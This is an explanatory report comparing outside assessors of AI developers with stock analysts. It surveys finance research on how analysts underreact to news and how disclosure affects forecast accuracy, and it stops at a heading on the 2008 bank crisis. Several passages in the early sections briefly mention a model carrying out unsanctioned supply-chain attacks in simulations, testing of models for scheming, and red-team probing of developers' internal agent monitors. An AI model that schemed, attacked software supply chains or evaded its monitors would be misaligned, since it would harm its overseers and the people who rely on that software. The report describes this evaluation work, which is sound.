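# Do outside assessors underreact to hidden risks in opaque AI developers? What research on stock analysts shows

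## Who judges AI developers from outside, and why compare them with stock analysts?

Outside assessors judge a company's risks without being part of it. Auditors, credit rating agencies and stock analysts have long done this work, and researchers in accounting and finance have spent decades checking how well they do it, especially when a company discloses little. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now have outside assessors too. Some test models before release, some grade the companies' published documents, and some hold legal powers over the companies. Stock analysts have also been forecasting Anthropic's revenue since November 2026. This report compares AI assessors with stock analysts because researchers have studied the accuracy of stock analysts extensively but have so far measured little of the AI assessors' accuracy.

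### What a stock analyst does

A sell-side analyst works for a bank or broker and publishes earnings forecasts and buy or sell recommendations on listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, explains the work of analysts in *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a guide for investors last reviewed in 2010. Buy-side analysts advise the fund that employs them, and independent analysts sell their research, often by subscription. Academic research has concentrated on sell-side analysts, whose forecasts commercial databases collect.

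An earnings forecast is a prediction of the profit, usually per share, that a company will report for a given quarter or year. Analysts also forecast revenue. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic's first day on the stock market, Patrick Walravens of Citizens Bank forecast that the company would take in $52.5 billion in 2026 and $137 billion in 2027, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026). The forecast error is the actual result minus the forecast. If Anthropic reports $50 billion for 2026, the error is minus $2.5 billion, which means the forecast was too optimistic. If Walravens then lowers his 2027 forecast to $120 billion, his forecast revision is minus $17 billion.

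That is why researchers like forecasts. Each gives a number and a date, so researchers can later check it against the actual result. With thousands of forecasts, they can study who was wrong, in which direction, and whether the errors were predictable from what the analyst already knew. Recommendations are harder to use because firms attach different meanings to "buy" and "hold", as the SEC warns investors, and companies publish no result that shows which recommendation was correct. Researchers have therefore studied earnings more than recommendations. *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2013) cites a count of more than 1,100 scholarly articles on analysts, of which 76% concerned earnings and 13% recommendations.

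Forecast databases don't show how analysts arrived at their forecasts, so Brown and colleagues asked them. They emailed 3,341 analysts and got 365 replies, then interviewed 18 of those who answered. The analysts named private phone calls with management as their most useful direct contact with a company, ahead of the conference calls that accompany earnings reports. More than half reported direct contact with the chief executive or finance chief of a typical company five or more times a year. The 11% response rate and reliance on self-reports are real weaknesses, but a database could not have supplied these answers.

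Who pays for analysts' work is a recurring concern in this research. Brokers usually give their research away and earn from the trades it prompts. Many also work for the companies their analysts cover, for example by managing share sales, and a company will be reluctant to hire a bank whose analyst dislikes its shares. US rules now forbid firms to promise favourable research in return for such business or to tie an analyst's pay to a particular deal. The analysts Brown and colleagues questioned reported pressure in both directions, rather than the steady pressure towards optimism that these incentives might suggest. For recommendations, 24% had felt pressure from their research managers to go higher and 15% to go lower. For earnings forecasts, 17% had felt pressure to go higher and 24% to go lower, which makes sense if executives like to announce results that beat the forecast. The analysts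 also said that accurate forecasts had little direct effect on their pay. They thought the most likely consequence of a forecast far below everyone else's was more credibility with clients, though they had an obvious motive to say so.

### Four terms

A company is opaque to the extent that outsiders can't learn its true condition from what it discloses. A bank that publishes a single total for its property loans is more opaque than one that breaks the total down by region and by how late borrowers are on their payments.

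A hidden loss is one that has occurred or is expected but does not yet appear in the company's published figures. A bank has a hidden loss when borrowers have stopped paying but its accounts still list their loans at full value.

A disclosure requirement obliges a company to publish specified information, whereas a company can stop voluntary disclosure whenever it likes. When Anthropic (2026) filed its registration statement with the SEC in October, it noted that nobody could buy or sell the offered shares until the statement took effect.

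Private access is information or contact that a company gives to a chosen assessor but not to the public, such as an analyst's phone call with a finance chief. Similarly, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, an unredacted copy of its own report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, for METR to review (METR, 2026).

Of the four, hidden loss is the hardest to apply to AI. The nearest counterpart is a serious flaw or incident that a developer's staff know about, or have good reason to expect, and that no published document mentions. But while a loss on a loan eventually appears as a number in the accounts, a dangerous tendency in a model may never cause harm, so an assessor who correctly warned of it can look wrong for years.

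### The outside assessors of AI developers in late 2026

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessment of AI developers starts from public information and publicly available products. They consider such assessment valuable but insufficient, because public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test and do not reveal whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Developers that grant private access usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees.

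Evaluators with private access come closest to seeing inside an AI developer. They work mainly with the model itself, often before release. OpenAI, for example, describes giving outside testers secure access to early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development.

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract from the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts large amounts of free model use from them. In 2026, according to its *Updates*, METR published summaries of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, along with several reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports. It also sent staff to attack the systems Anthropic and OpenAI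 use to monitor their agents internally. Each exercise lasted three weeks and revealed new vulnerabilities.

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend, and publishes a short finding for each model. In December 2025 it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.2 "unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm via scheming". In February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Databases of earnings forecasts have no real equivalent of such a refusal, since an analyst who stops covering a company drops out of the data.

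The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. It has tested more than 30 of them and publishes results on named models. In September 2026, for example, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others depend on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The UK government says it also uses AISI's findings in its daily dealings with AI companies and national security partners.

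Index makers work from public documents and publish scores or rankings. For example, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers on how much they disclose. A low score is evidence of opacity, and treating it as evidence of danger requires a further inference.

Regulators see what the law lets them demand. The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, can require documents from developers but must keep much of what it collects confidential. It publishes guidance and decisions.

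Forecasters work on public platforms such as Metaculus or in small research groups, and most of their information is available to any reader of the news. They publish probabilities and dates for specific events. In AI, these forecasts are the most similar in form to earnings forecasts, because a well-written question is answered on a set date.

Stock analysts are the newest outside assessors of AI developers. They had long covered Alphabet and Meta, but the AI laboratory is only one part of each of those much larger businesses. Anthropic's business is its models, and its share sale in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Banks that manage a share sale must wait before publishing research on the company (40 days, when the SEC last reviewed its guide), so the first ratings came from firms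 outside the deal. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reported five "buy" ratings on the first day. By 1 December there were at least a dozen ratings, three of them neutral and none recommending a sale, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). Analysts have a reputation for optimism, but these ratings are not yet evidence of error, since shares sold at the offer price of $83 were worth about $110 by then.

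These analysts see the prospectus, in which Anthropic warns investors about AI systems acting on their own (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks*, 2026). They publish price targets and forecasts of revenue and profit, and they consider safety mainly as something that might affect those numbers. Walravens listed unexpected model behaviour among his main risks, alongside competition from Google and OpenAI. When Anthropic delayed training its next model until January, Ygal Arounian of the broker Wedbush wrote that he expected no material effect on revenue unless the delays grew longer. His clients pay him to assess effects like that, but METR would have asked a different question.

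### The two groups side by side

| | Sell-side analysts of listed companies | Outside assessors of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge | Future earnings and the value of the shares | Dangerous abilities and behaviour of models, and the developer's safeguards; for investors' analysts, revenue |
| What the company discloses | Quarterly and annual reports in a prescribed form, plus voluntary guidance | Largely what the developer chooses, plus some newer legal duties; more under contract to a few evaluators |
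| Who pays | The analyst's bank or broker, out of trading commissions and other business | Donors for METR, taxpayers for AISI and regulators, brokers for investors' analysts |
| When the truth comes out | Within months for earnings; sometimes years later for hidden losses | At no fixed date: after an incident, through an investigation, or never |

The last row poses the biggest problem. Apollo Research's judgment of GPT-5.2 is dated and is a kind of prediction, but it gives no probability and no date for checking whether it was right. A year without catastrophe would be consistent with both the judgment and its opposite, since a model that can do great harm need not do it. Disagreement about what counts as a danger adds to the problem, whereas accountants who dispute the size of a bank's loss still roughly agree on what a loss is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum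 et al., 2026) describes a field that lacks a stable scientific consensus and whose practices conflict with established ways of managing risk.

### The claim to test

The usual story about opaque companies is that outsiders miss what weak disclosure conceals and adjust too slowly once the news arrives. Finance researchers call the slow adjustment underreaction. An analyst who underreacts revises a forecast in the right direction but by too little, so later errors and revisions can be predicted from the first revision. If bad news justifies cutting a forecast from $10 a share to $6 and the analyst cuts it only to $8, the next revision will probably be another cut. Researchers can detect this pattern across thousands of forecasts without knowing what any one analyst should have forecast.

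Either part could be false for AI. Outsiders may not miss hidden problems, because an evaluator can run the model and watch what it does, whereas a stock analyst cannot open a bank's loan files. A developer that says little therefore conceals less than a bank that does the same. Evaluators have also shown that they will contradict a company that gave them access. METR (2026) wrote in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger of AI automating AI research, did not adequately support its own conclusion. Outsiders might also err in the other direction and assume the worst about a developer that has merely said little. However, evaluators see only what their contracts cover, and few of the people who judge AI developers have a contract.

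Slow adjustment might not carry over to AI assessors either. In finance, it is usually explained partly by analysts' attachment to their earlier forecasts and to the managers who take their calls. AI evaluators test each new model afresh, and METR, at least, has no company money to lose. AI news also tends to come as alarming single events, which could just as easily cause overreaction. This is hard to settle because there are few repeated numerical judgments by the same assessor. A forecaster who raises a probability from 10% to 15% after an incident may be clinging to an old view or may have weighed thin evidence correctly. One revision isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but a run of further moves in the same direction, across many forecasters and incidents, could be.

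## How slowly do analysts adjust to news, and is it worse where disclosure is weak?

A little algebra shows how researchers can detect underreaction without knowing how far any one forecast should have moved. Suppose an analyst's new forecast is a weighted average of her old forecast and the rational expectation, meaning the best forecast anyone could make from the information available that day. Call the weight on the old forecast L. Then:

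new forecast = L × old forecast + (1 − L) × rational expectation

An analyst whose L is 0 adjusts fully to the news, and one whose L is 1 ignores it. Suppose an analyst whose L is 0.4 has been forecasting earnings of $10 a share when news arrives that justifies a forecast of $5. Her new forecast is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5, or $7, a revision of −$3. If the company then reports $5, her forecast error is −$2.

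The revision and the error stand in a fixed ratio. News opened a gap of $5 between the old forecast and the rational expectation. Her revision closed a share 1 − L of that gap and left a share L for later, so:

expected later error = L / (1 − L) × revision

In the example, 0.4 / 0.6 is two-thirds, and two-thirds of −3 is −2. Because the formula no longer includes the rational expectation, researchers can estimate L from forecasts and results alone. They estimate the slope b, which is how much error follows each dollar of revision on average, and L equals b / (1 + b).

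We can't estimate L from one company, because it might report $6.50 or $3 for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Over thousands of forecasts, such surprises largely cancel out, and any error that the revisions still predict is a sign that analysts adjusted too little or too much.

Later revisions offer another way to estimate L. If no more news arrives, the analyst in the example next moves from $7 to $5.80 and then to $5.32. Her revisions are −3, −1.2 and −0.48, and each one after the first is L, or 0.4, times the one before. Overreaction fits the same formula with a negative L. An analyst whose L is −0.2 would cut her forecast from $10 to $4, which is $1 less than the $5 the company earns.

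The economists Coibion and Gorodnichenko first used this test on inflation forecasts. It can mislead when researchers apply it to the average of several people's forecasts. Suppose ten analysts each hear a different unreliable rumour about the same company. Each is right to adjust their forecast only part of the way, so the average also adjusts only part of the way, although the ten rumours together would justify nearly the full adjustment. The average therefore appears to underreact even though no analyst has made a mistake. To test whether individuals underreact, researchers have to track each analyst's forecasts.

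### Forecasts of near-term earnings

In *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly*, Bouchaud, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used I/B/E/S, a large database of analysts' forecasts, to study about 54,000 company-years from financial years ending between 1989 and 2015. For each company they took the median of the forecasts that analysts issued within 45 days of the annual results. They compared this median with the median forecast a year earlier for the same financial year, and with what the company reported.

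The slope was 0.165, which makes L, the weight on the old forecast, about 0.14. If news justified a cut from $10 to $6, the typical forecast a year after the old one would be $6.56, reflecting 86% of the news. If forecasts absorb news at a steady rate, an annual L of 0.14 implies that the old forecast still has a weight of about 0.6 after one quarter, close to the 0.55 that Coibion and Gorodnichenko found for inflation forecasters. Inflation forecasters don't rely on phone calls with a company's managers or income from its share sales, so stock analysts' conflicts of interest can't be the whole explanation.

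The estimate from successive revisions was lower, at 0.06. It uses about a third of the data, because few analysts forecast three years ahead, and Bouchaud and colleagues could not distinguish it statistically from 0.14. They also estimated L separately for 6,938 analysts and got an average of 0.16, so the sluggishness is not just a by-product of averaging. But more than a quarter of these analysts had a negative L, which indicates overreaction. With only about 23 observations per analyst, some of those negative values must be due to chance.

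Workload seems to play a part. Analysts who covered more industries had stickier forecasts, while those who covered more companies within the same number of industries had less sticky ones, perhaps because each company taught them something about the others. Experienced analysts seemed to adjust faster, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for workload. Bouchaud and colleagues also discuss a more charitable explanation of the whole pattern, from Markov and Tamayo. Analysts may not know how a company's earnings behave over time and may be learning it slowly, so their errors could follow a pattern even if they reason well. Bouchaud and colleagues think this is harder to reconcile with their results for individual analysts.

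Earlier researchers had asked a simpler question, whether analysts react enough to last year's results. *Analyst underreaction to past information about earnings* (Constantinou, Forbes and Skerratt, 2000) describes the best-known test, which Abarbanell and Bernard published in 1992. They took forecasts for 178 companies between 1976 and 1986 from Value Line, a subscription investment research firm, and compared each forecast error with the change in the company's earnings the year before. For every dollar by which earnings had fallen, forecasts were about 8 cents too high before the first quarterly report and 3 cents too high after the third.

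When a company's earnings surprise investors, its share price tends to keep moving in the direction of the surprise for months, a pattern researchers call drift. Abarbanell and Bernard, who had hoped to explain drift, concluded that analysts did underreact, but far too little to account for it.

A published forecast may not be what the analyst believes, which complicates all these studies. Francis and Philbrick (1993) also used forecasts from Value Line, where a separate group chose which shares to recommend. Forecasts were about 12% too high for companies that the group rated a sell, against 3% for companies it rated a buy. Once Francis and Philbrick allowed for the recommendation, they no longer found significant underreaction to last year's earnings. They suspected that the analysts understood the bad news but published flattering forecasts to keep managers talking to them. Constantinou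 and colleagues ran the same check on one investment bank's forecasts for 420 British companies between 1990 and 1995. They found the same underreaction as Abarbanell and Bernard, 8 cents in the dollar, and it remained after they allowed for recommendations. So analysts' wish to stay on good terms with managers may explain part of the delay, but probably not all of it.

### Do analysts take good news more readily than bad?

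Outside assessors are usually said to underreact to bad news in particular. Easterwood and Nutt (1999), whose work Constantinou and colleagues also describe, measured analysts' reactions separately for companies whose earnings had just fallen steeply, those whose earnings had just jumped, and those in between. Analysts underreacted to the steep falls and overreacted to the jumps, so both errors reflected optimism.

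The British data support half of this. Constantinou and colleagues found that analysts overreacted to big rises in earnings, but did not find that analysts adjusted more slowly to steep falls than to ordinary changes. They also reported a much larger effect for companies whose earnings fell two years running: 67 cents of error for each dollar of the earlier fall. That number deserves little weight because they picked these companies using the second year's earnings, which the analysts were trying to forecast. Any analyst who thought a recovery possible would look too optimistic in a sample of only companies that failed to recover. Constantinou and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that analysts usually have some idea of which way next year's earnings will go, but that is much weaker than knowing the direction in advance.

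The optimism may be limited to the period studied. In *Trends in analyst earnings forecast properties*, Ciccone (2005) found that quarterly forecasts for profitable companies had become pessimistic, and that forecasts for loss-making companies, once clearly too high, were about as likely to be too low as too high by the end of his sample. Consistent with this change, more analysts told Brown and colleagues that they faced pressure to lower earnings forecasts than to raise them.

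Estimates of optimism and underreaction also depend on how researchers treat extreme forecast errors. Abarbanell and Lehavy (2003) showed that companies fall far short of forecasts more often than they beat them by the same margin, and that the large shortfalls are also more extreme. Among small errors, results slightly above the forecast are more common. A study that keeps the large shortfalls can find optimism or underreaction where one that trims them as outliers finds none. Some of these shortfalls may be deliberate. Managers who expect a poor year sometimes take every write-off they can at once, which makes a forecast that was sensible at the time look wildly optimistic. Constantinou and colleagues looked for this among British companies that the bank had just downgraded to a sell and did not find it.

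*Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (Matera, November 2025) examines how analysts respond to the way executives talk, as distinct from the numbers they announce. Matera collected 35,203 transcripts of the conference calls in which 5,370 US companies presented their annual results. He trained statistical models to predict, from the text, both the analysts' forecasts and the earnings the company later reported. He then had a language model rewrite the executives' remarks to put more stress on one theme, without changing any figures, and ran the rewritten text through the same models.

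More talk of uncertainty lowered the predicted forecasts by 0.09% of the share price and the predicted earnings by 0.41%. More cheerful wording raised forecasts by 0.35% and earnings by only 0.26%. So analysts seem to give too little weight to what executives say about risk and too much to their optimism, which is close to what Easterwood and Nutt described. However, these are a model's predictions about hypothetical calls, and rewording a speech can't change what a company earns. The results more likely mean that executives who dwell on uncertainty tend to have worse years ahead than analysts expect. Matera also reports identical figures for different kinds of wording, which looks like a copying error. It affects the result on optimism, so the result on uncertainty is more reliable.

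### Forecasts of long-run growth

Analysts tend to overreact, not underreact, when they forecast a company's earnings growth over several years. La Porta found in the 1990s that shares with the most optimistic long-run forecasts went on to earn lower returns than shares with the most pessimistic ones. *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019) revisits this finding and argues that fast growth does make a company more likely to turn out to be a rare giant like Google, but analysts overestimate how much more likely.

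Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 companies becomes a giant, but 5 in 100 do among those that have grown fast for some years. Analysts who treat the chance for fast growers as 20 in 100 are right to raise their estimate, but they raise it too far. Their upward revisions will predict disappointing results, so L in the formula will be negative.

Bouchaud and colleagues report that Bordalo and colleagues ran the error-on-revision test on both kinds of forecast. They also found that analysts revised too little when forecasting earnings over the next year or two, but that analysts revised too much when forecasting long-run growth. Analysts following the same companies therefore err in both directions, and the main difference is how far ahead they are forecasting.

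It is less clear why the horizon should matter. One possibility is that analysts forecasting next year's earnings start from a specific earlier number, which is easy to cling to, and see the result within months. Their forecasts of growth over several years depend more on their impression of what kind of company it is. Another possibility is that the pattern of news matters more than the horizon. In a model by Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, investors underreact to single items of news and overreact to a string of good or bad news, and a company with a high long-run forecast has usually had a string of good news.

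Anyone who predicts that outside assessors will underreact therefore has to specify what the assessors are forecasting. The evidence for underreaction comes from forecasts of specific quantities that are soon measured. An assessor estimating the chance that a company will be transformed or ruined within a decade is more like an analyst forecasting long-run growth, who is more likely to overreact to dramatic news than to underreact.

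### Is the delay longer for companies that are hard to read?

Zhang (2006), in *Information Uncertainty and Stock Returns*, reasoned that if people are slow to absorb news, they should be slowest when its meaning is unclear. He treated this "information uncertainty" as higher for companies that were small, young or followed by few analysts, since outsiders have less to go on, and for companies with more disagreement among analysts, more volatile share prices or more volatile cash flows.

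His test used US shares from 1983 to 2001. Each month he sorted companies by whether analysts had raised or lowered their earnings forecasts, split each group into tenths by uncertainty, and recorded the return on the shares over the following month. If investors took in news at once, last month's revision would not help to predict this month's return. On average it did. Shares returned 1.84% in the month after an upward revision and 0.72% after a downward one. The gap was much wider for companies that were hard to read:

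| Companies | Return in the month after bad news | Return in the month after good news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least volatile tenth by share price | 1.25% | 1.71% | 0.46 points |
| Most volatile tenth by share price | −0.23% | 2.16% | 2.39 points |
| Tenth with the most analysts | 0.94% | 1.63% | 0.69 points |
| Tenth with the fewest analysts | 0.10% | 2.28% | 2.18 points |

Uncertainty had a larger effect after bad news. The difference between the most and least uncertain companies was then statistically significant on five of the six measures, all except analysts' disagreement. After good news, it was significant only for company size and the number of analysts. Bad news about uncertain companies predicted returns for at least six months, while good news did so for only one or two. Zhang thinks limits on short selling explain part of this, because investors who can't bet against an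 overpriced share can't push its price down.

These results concern share prices, but a companion paper Zhang published the same year found the same pattern in analysts' forecasts. Where uncertainty was high, forecasts stayed too low after good news and too high after bad news, and later revisions continued in the direction of the news. Bouchaud and colleagues used different methods and found something similar, with L higher for companies with volatile earnings. They wonder whether analysts of such companies give up on being accurate.

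None of this isolates poor disclosure, as Zhang is careful to point out. He writes the uncertainty of a piece of news as the sum of two variances, one for how erratic the business is and one for how noisy the information about it is, and he says that he can't separate them. The two have opposite implications for how much an outsider should react. When the news is noisy but right on average, the best weight to give it is:

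weight on the news = business variance / (business variance + noise variance)

Suppose analysts expect two companies to earn $10 a share each, and a new report on each implies $5. The first has a steady business and unclear accounts, with a business variance of 1 and a noise variance of 3. The best weight on the new report is a quarter, so the forecast should fall only to $8.75. The second has an erratic business and clear accounts, with a business variance of 3 and a noise variance of 1. The best weight is three-quarters, so the forecast should fall to $6.25. Total uncertainty is 4 in both cases, so a measure of the total alone would treat them as the same.

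So a small revision about an opaque company may be correct. The analyst who stops at $8.75 is not underreacting, because results will on average come in at $8.75 and her errors will show no pattern. Opacity causes underreaction only if people revise their estimates even less than the noise warrants. Zhang's evidence that they do is the price drift, because prices should not keep moving in the same direction once they have moved by the right amount.

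*Huge If True* (Graeber, Roth and colleagues, 2026) did not find that extra drift in a sample of nearly 250,000 earnings announcements by more than 7,500 US companies between 1984 and 2023. The study counted a company as harder to value if its accounts could support a wider range of valuations, based on how investors priced other companies in its industry. Investors reacted less, on average, to earnings surprises from harder-to-value companies. For most companies, a surprise worth 0.1% of the share price moved the shares by about 0.2% over five days, and a one-standard-deviation rise in valuation difficulty reduced that response by roughly a seventh. The effect reversed for surprises near zero, where investors reacted more strongly to hard-to-value companies.

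Graeber and colleagues explain this without assuming that investors are biased. An investor who isn't sure how earnings translate into value will suspect that a huge surprise is a fluke of the accounts, because companies rarely change in value that much overnight, but has no such reason to doubt a small surprise. They tested this explanation in an experiment with almost 900 Americans who held trading accounts. Some participants had to read extra text and answer within 40 seconds, and they responded less to large surprises and more to small ones than the other participants did.

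The share prices of hard-to-value companies then showed no more drift than those of other companies, which suggests investors reacted less because the news warranted a smaller reaction. This conflicts with Zhang's findings, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Zhang studied the months after analysts' revisions, up to 2001, and his measures include the volatility of the business itself. Graeber and colleagues studied earnings announcements and tried to measure only the difficulty of turning earnings into a valuation. That difficulty is closer to the opacity an outsider faces, though a company can disclose a great deal and still be hard to value.

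### Do companies that disclose more get better forecasts?

Lang and Lundholm measured disclosure directly in *Corporate disclosure policy and analyst behavior* (1996), using ratings of how informative companies were. A committee of the Financial Analysts Federation, a professional body, had published the ratings for 1985 to 1989. Companies with better ratings had more analysts following them. Those analysts made more accurate forecasts, disagreed less with one another, and revised their forecasts less erratically.

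Analysts may rate a company's disclosure highly because they found the company easy to forecast, so a committee of an analysts' association is not an ideal judge of disclosure. Barron and colleagues (1999) got a similar result using the SEC's ratings of the section of the annual report in which managers discuss their results, which reduces this concern.

Comparisons between countries also link greater disclosure to more accurate forecasts. Hope (2003), in *Disclosure Practices, Enforcement of Accounting Standards, and Analysts' Forecast Accuracy*, studied companies in 22 countries and found that forecasts were more accurate for companies whose annual reports disclosed more, and in countries that enforced their accounting rules more strictly. Disclosure mattered more where few analysts followed a company, and enforcement mattered more where the rules gave managers a wider choice of accounting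 methods. In another 2003 paper, Hope found that companies that explained their accounting policies had smaller forecast errors, even after accounting for their other disclosures. Higgins (1998), in *Analyst Forecasting Performance in Seven Countries*, studied more than 11,000 companies between 1991 and 1995 and found that forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic in countries that required more disclosure.

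Nonfinancial information may help too. *ESG reports improve accuracy of analyst forecasts of financial performance*, a Boston College research summary, describes smaller forecast errors for companies that published separate reports on their social responsibility. Those reports also made up for some of the harm that weak financial disclosure did to accuracy.

Disclosure does not help everywhere, though. In *Loss Firms' Annual Report Narratives and Share Price Anticipation of Earnings* (2007), Schleicher, Hussainey and Walker separated loss-making companies from profitable ones. They reasoned that a profit is a fair guide to next year's profit, but a loss is a poor guide to later earnings because a company can't go on losing money for ever. Investors in a loss-making company therefore need to know why it is losing money and when that will stop.

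The study measured disclosure by using a computer to count the sentences in each annual report that looked ahead and concerned profit. A sentence counted if it combined a word such as "expect" or "outlook" with one such as "margin" or "earnings". The study then measured how well this year's share price movements anticipated next year's change in earnings. Among loss-making companies, prices anticipated earnings significantly better when the report contained many such sentences. Among profitable companies, the number of sentences made no such difference.

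Schleicher and colleagues acknowledge that counting sentences ignores whether they are true, and that managers of struggling companies tend to blame outside forces that they say will soon pass. An earlier Canadian study that they cite is mildly reassuring, since 195 of the 274 companies that predicted the direction of a change in their performance were right. Schleicher and colleagues' result, like Zhang's main one, is evidence about share prices, not analysts. It still fits Hope's finding that disclosure matters more where few analysts follow a company, because both suggest that disclosure helps most when outsiders have little else to rely on.

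### Does disclosure cause the accuracy?

In all these comparisons, something other than disclosure could explain the results. A company with an erratic business is hard to forecast however much it publishes, and its managers may publish less because they can't predict its results either and dislike being wrong in public. A water utility, for example, can issue a detailed forecast and meet it, while a start-up developing a single drug can't. In a sample with enough of both, companies that disclose more will have more accurate forecasts even if no analyst reads the disclosures. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, because countries with demanding disclosure rules also differ in their industries, investors and courts.

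One remedy is to compare companies within the same industry. Gelb and Zarowin (2000) did this in *Corporate Disclosure Policy and the Informativeness of Stock Prices* and still found that share prices predicted future earnings better for companies that disclosed a lot than for those that disclosed little. Matching by industry avoids comparing a utility with a drug company, but it can still pair two drug companies when only one has a product that works.

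The apparent benefits of disclosure have sometimes disappeared when researchers better accounted for companies choosing how much to disclose. Zhang cites a 2003 study by Cohen of the cost of capital, the return that investors demand for holding a company's shares. Better reporting seemed to lower it, but the relation disappeared once Cohen adjusted for the reasons companies choose good reporting. Zhang also cites a 1997 study by Botosan, which found that more disclosure went with a lower cost of capital only for companies with few analysts. The cost of capital is different from forecast accuracy, but research on both has to deal with companies choosing their own disclosure.

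The best evidence on cause comes from *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?* by Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng, which used a randomly assigned change in how quickly and cheaply investors could get companies' compulsory filings. Analysts' forecasts for the affected companies became more accurate, less optimistic, less bold and closer to one another, and analysts covered fewer companies. Because the assignment was random, differences in how erratic the companies' businesses were can't explain these changes.

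The filings became easier to read, but the rules on what companies had to put in them stayed the same. Analysts may have learned little new, but their clients could now check an optimistic forecast against the company's own documents. The question in the paper's title is whether that holds analysts back. If it does, disclosure improves forecasts partly by making it riskier for analysts to publish ones they don't believe. That would reduce the tact that Francis and Philbrick suspected, but it wouldn't make analysts think faster. The later sections on disclosure requirements cover how far particular changes in the law have had such effects.

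Analysts can be slow to adjust for reasons unrelated to disclosure. *When attention is away, analysts misplay* (Bourveau, Garel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.1 million forecasts from 1985 to 2015 to compare analysts who followed the same company in the same quarter. These analysts had the same public information, so disclosure can't explain the differences between them. Some were distracted because they also covered companies in an industry that was having an extremely good or bad quarter on the stock market. The distracted analysts revised their forecasts less often, and their forecasts were 1.4% less accurate. That effect is small, though larger than the average advantage of working for one of the biggest brokers. It appeared only the first time an analyst went through such a distraction, perhaps because analysts learned from the experience.

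Investors may be able to use disagreement among analysts as a sign that a company is withholding bad news. *Corporate Disclosure, Analyst Forecast Dispersion, and Stock Returns* starts from earlier findings that companies tend to delay bad news and that analysts disagree more when a company is holding something back. If both are true, disagreement should come before poor results. The article reports that companies with more disagreement were more likely to have poor earnings in the next quarter.

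Agreement among analysts is a much weaker signal. Guedj and Bouchaud's *Experts' earning forecasts*, which covers American, European, British and Japanese shares from 1987 to 2004, found that analysts' forecasts were five to ten times closer to one another than to the actual result. Forecasts made a year ahead were about as accurate as assuming that earnings would not change. The herding was strongest in the early 1990s and during the internet bubble, so investors who trusted the consensus in those years were relying on analysts who were mostly copying each other.

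## What did outsiders miss when banks' losses were hidden?

The research described so far mostly concerns profits that companies announce within months, but a hidden loss can stay out of the accounts for years. The best-documented case is the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. American lenders had made many subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. Banks bundled these loans into securities and sold them to investors, but kept much of the risk, partly through separate companies they had promised to support. House prices began to fall in July 2006, and more borrowers stopped paying. Many banks had financed their holdings with short-term borrowing, so they depended on lenders who could stop lending within days.

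Outsiders can miss a bank's loss because the bank published nothing that would reveal it, or because they did not use a warning it did publish. A new disclosure requirement would help in the first case but might not in the second.

### How late were the banks' disclosures?

Bischof, Laux and Leuz (2020), in *Accounting for Financial Stability*, examined what 20 banks published between late 2006 and late 2008. Ten were American and together held 71% of the assets of all listed US banks. The other ten were European and included small banks that failed early. Twelve of the 20 went through a bailout, takeover, bank run or bankruptcy. The sample therefore represents large and troubled banks rather than typical ones.

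Accounting rules did not require banks to report their subprime holdings. Only JP Morgan and BNP Paribas mentioned theirs in their 2006 annual reports, and only in basic terms. Most of the others gave no figures until September 2007 or later. By then several lenders had collapsed, rating agencies had downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities, and BNP Paribas had closed three funds because it could no longer value their assets.

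Some banks made reassuring early statements that soon looked wrong. In August 2007 Deutsche Bank said it was "not exposed" and Dexia said it was "well protected". Deutsche Bank reported write-downs (cuts to the stated value of its assets) in October, and Dexia needed a bailout a year later. The German bank IKB published an annual report on 28 June 2007 that did not mention subprime, and on 20 July it called its exposure "insignificant". On 30 July it issued a profit warning about a company it had promised to lend to, which had invested heavily in subprime securities, and two days later it needed a bailout. Deutsche Bank and other lenders had cut IKB's credit before the profit warning, so some outsiders saw the risk well before the public did.

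On 5 October 2007 Merrill Lynch announced write-downs of $4.5 billion, and by 24 October it had raised them to $7.9 billion. It then put its remaining subprime exposure at $5.7 billion, after subtracting the protection it had bought from other firms. Three months later, when it was less clear that this protection would work, Merrill disclosed an exposure of $46 billion without subtracting it.

Bischof and colleagues describe the revisions as frequent but do not count them. Some were probably honest, since banks were also learning how bad their assets were. But a bank can report how many subprime securities it holds before it can value them, and most banks had not reported even that.

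Asking the bank directly did not always help. On 1 August 2007 the SEC wrote to Lehman Brothers about its subprime mortgages. Lehman replied that it thought the chance of a material loss was remote. The SEC closed the matter on 19 September with no further comments, and Lehman went bankrupt a year later.

### Did investors wait for the banks to speak?

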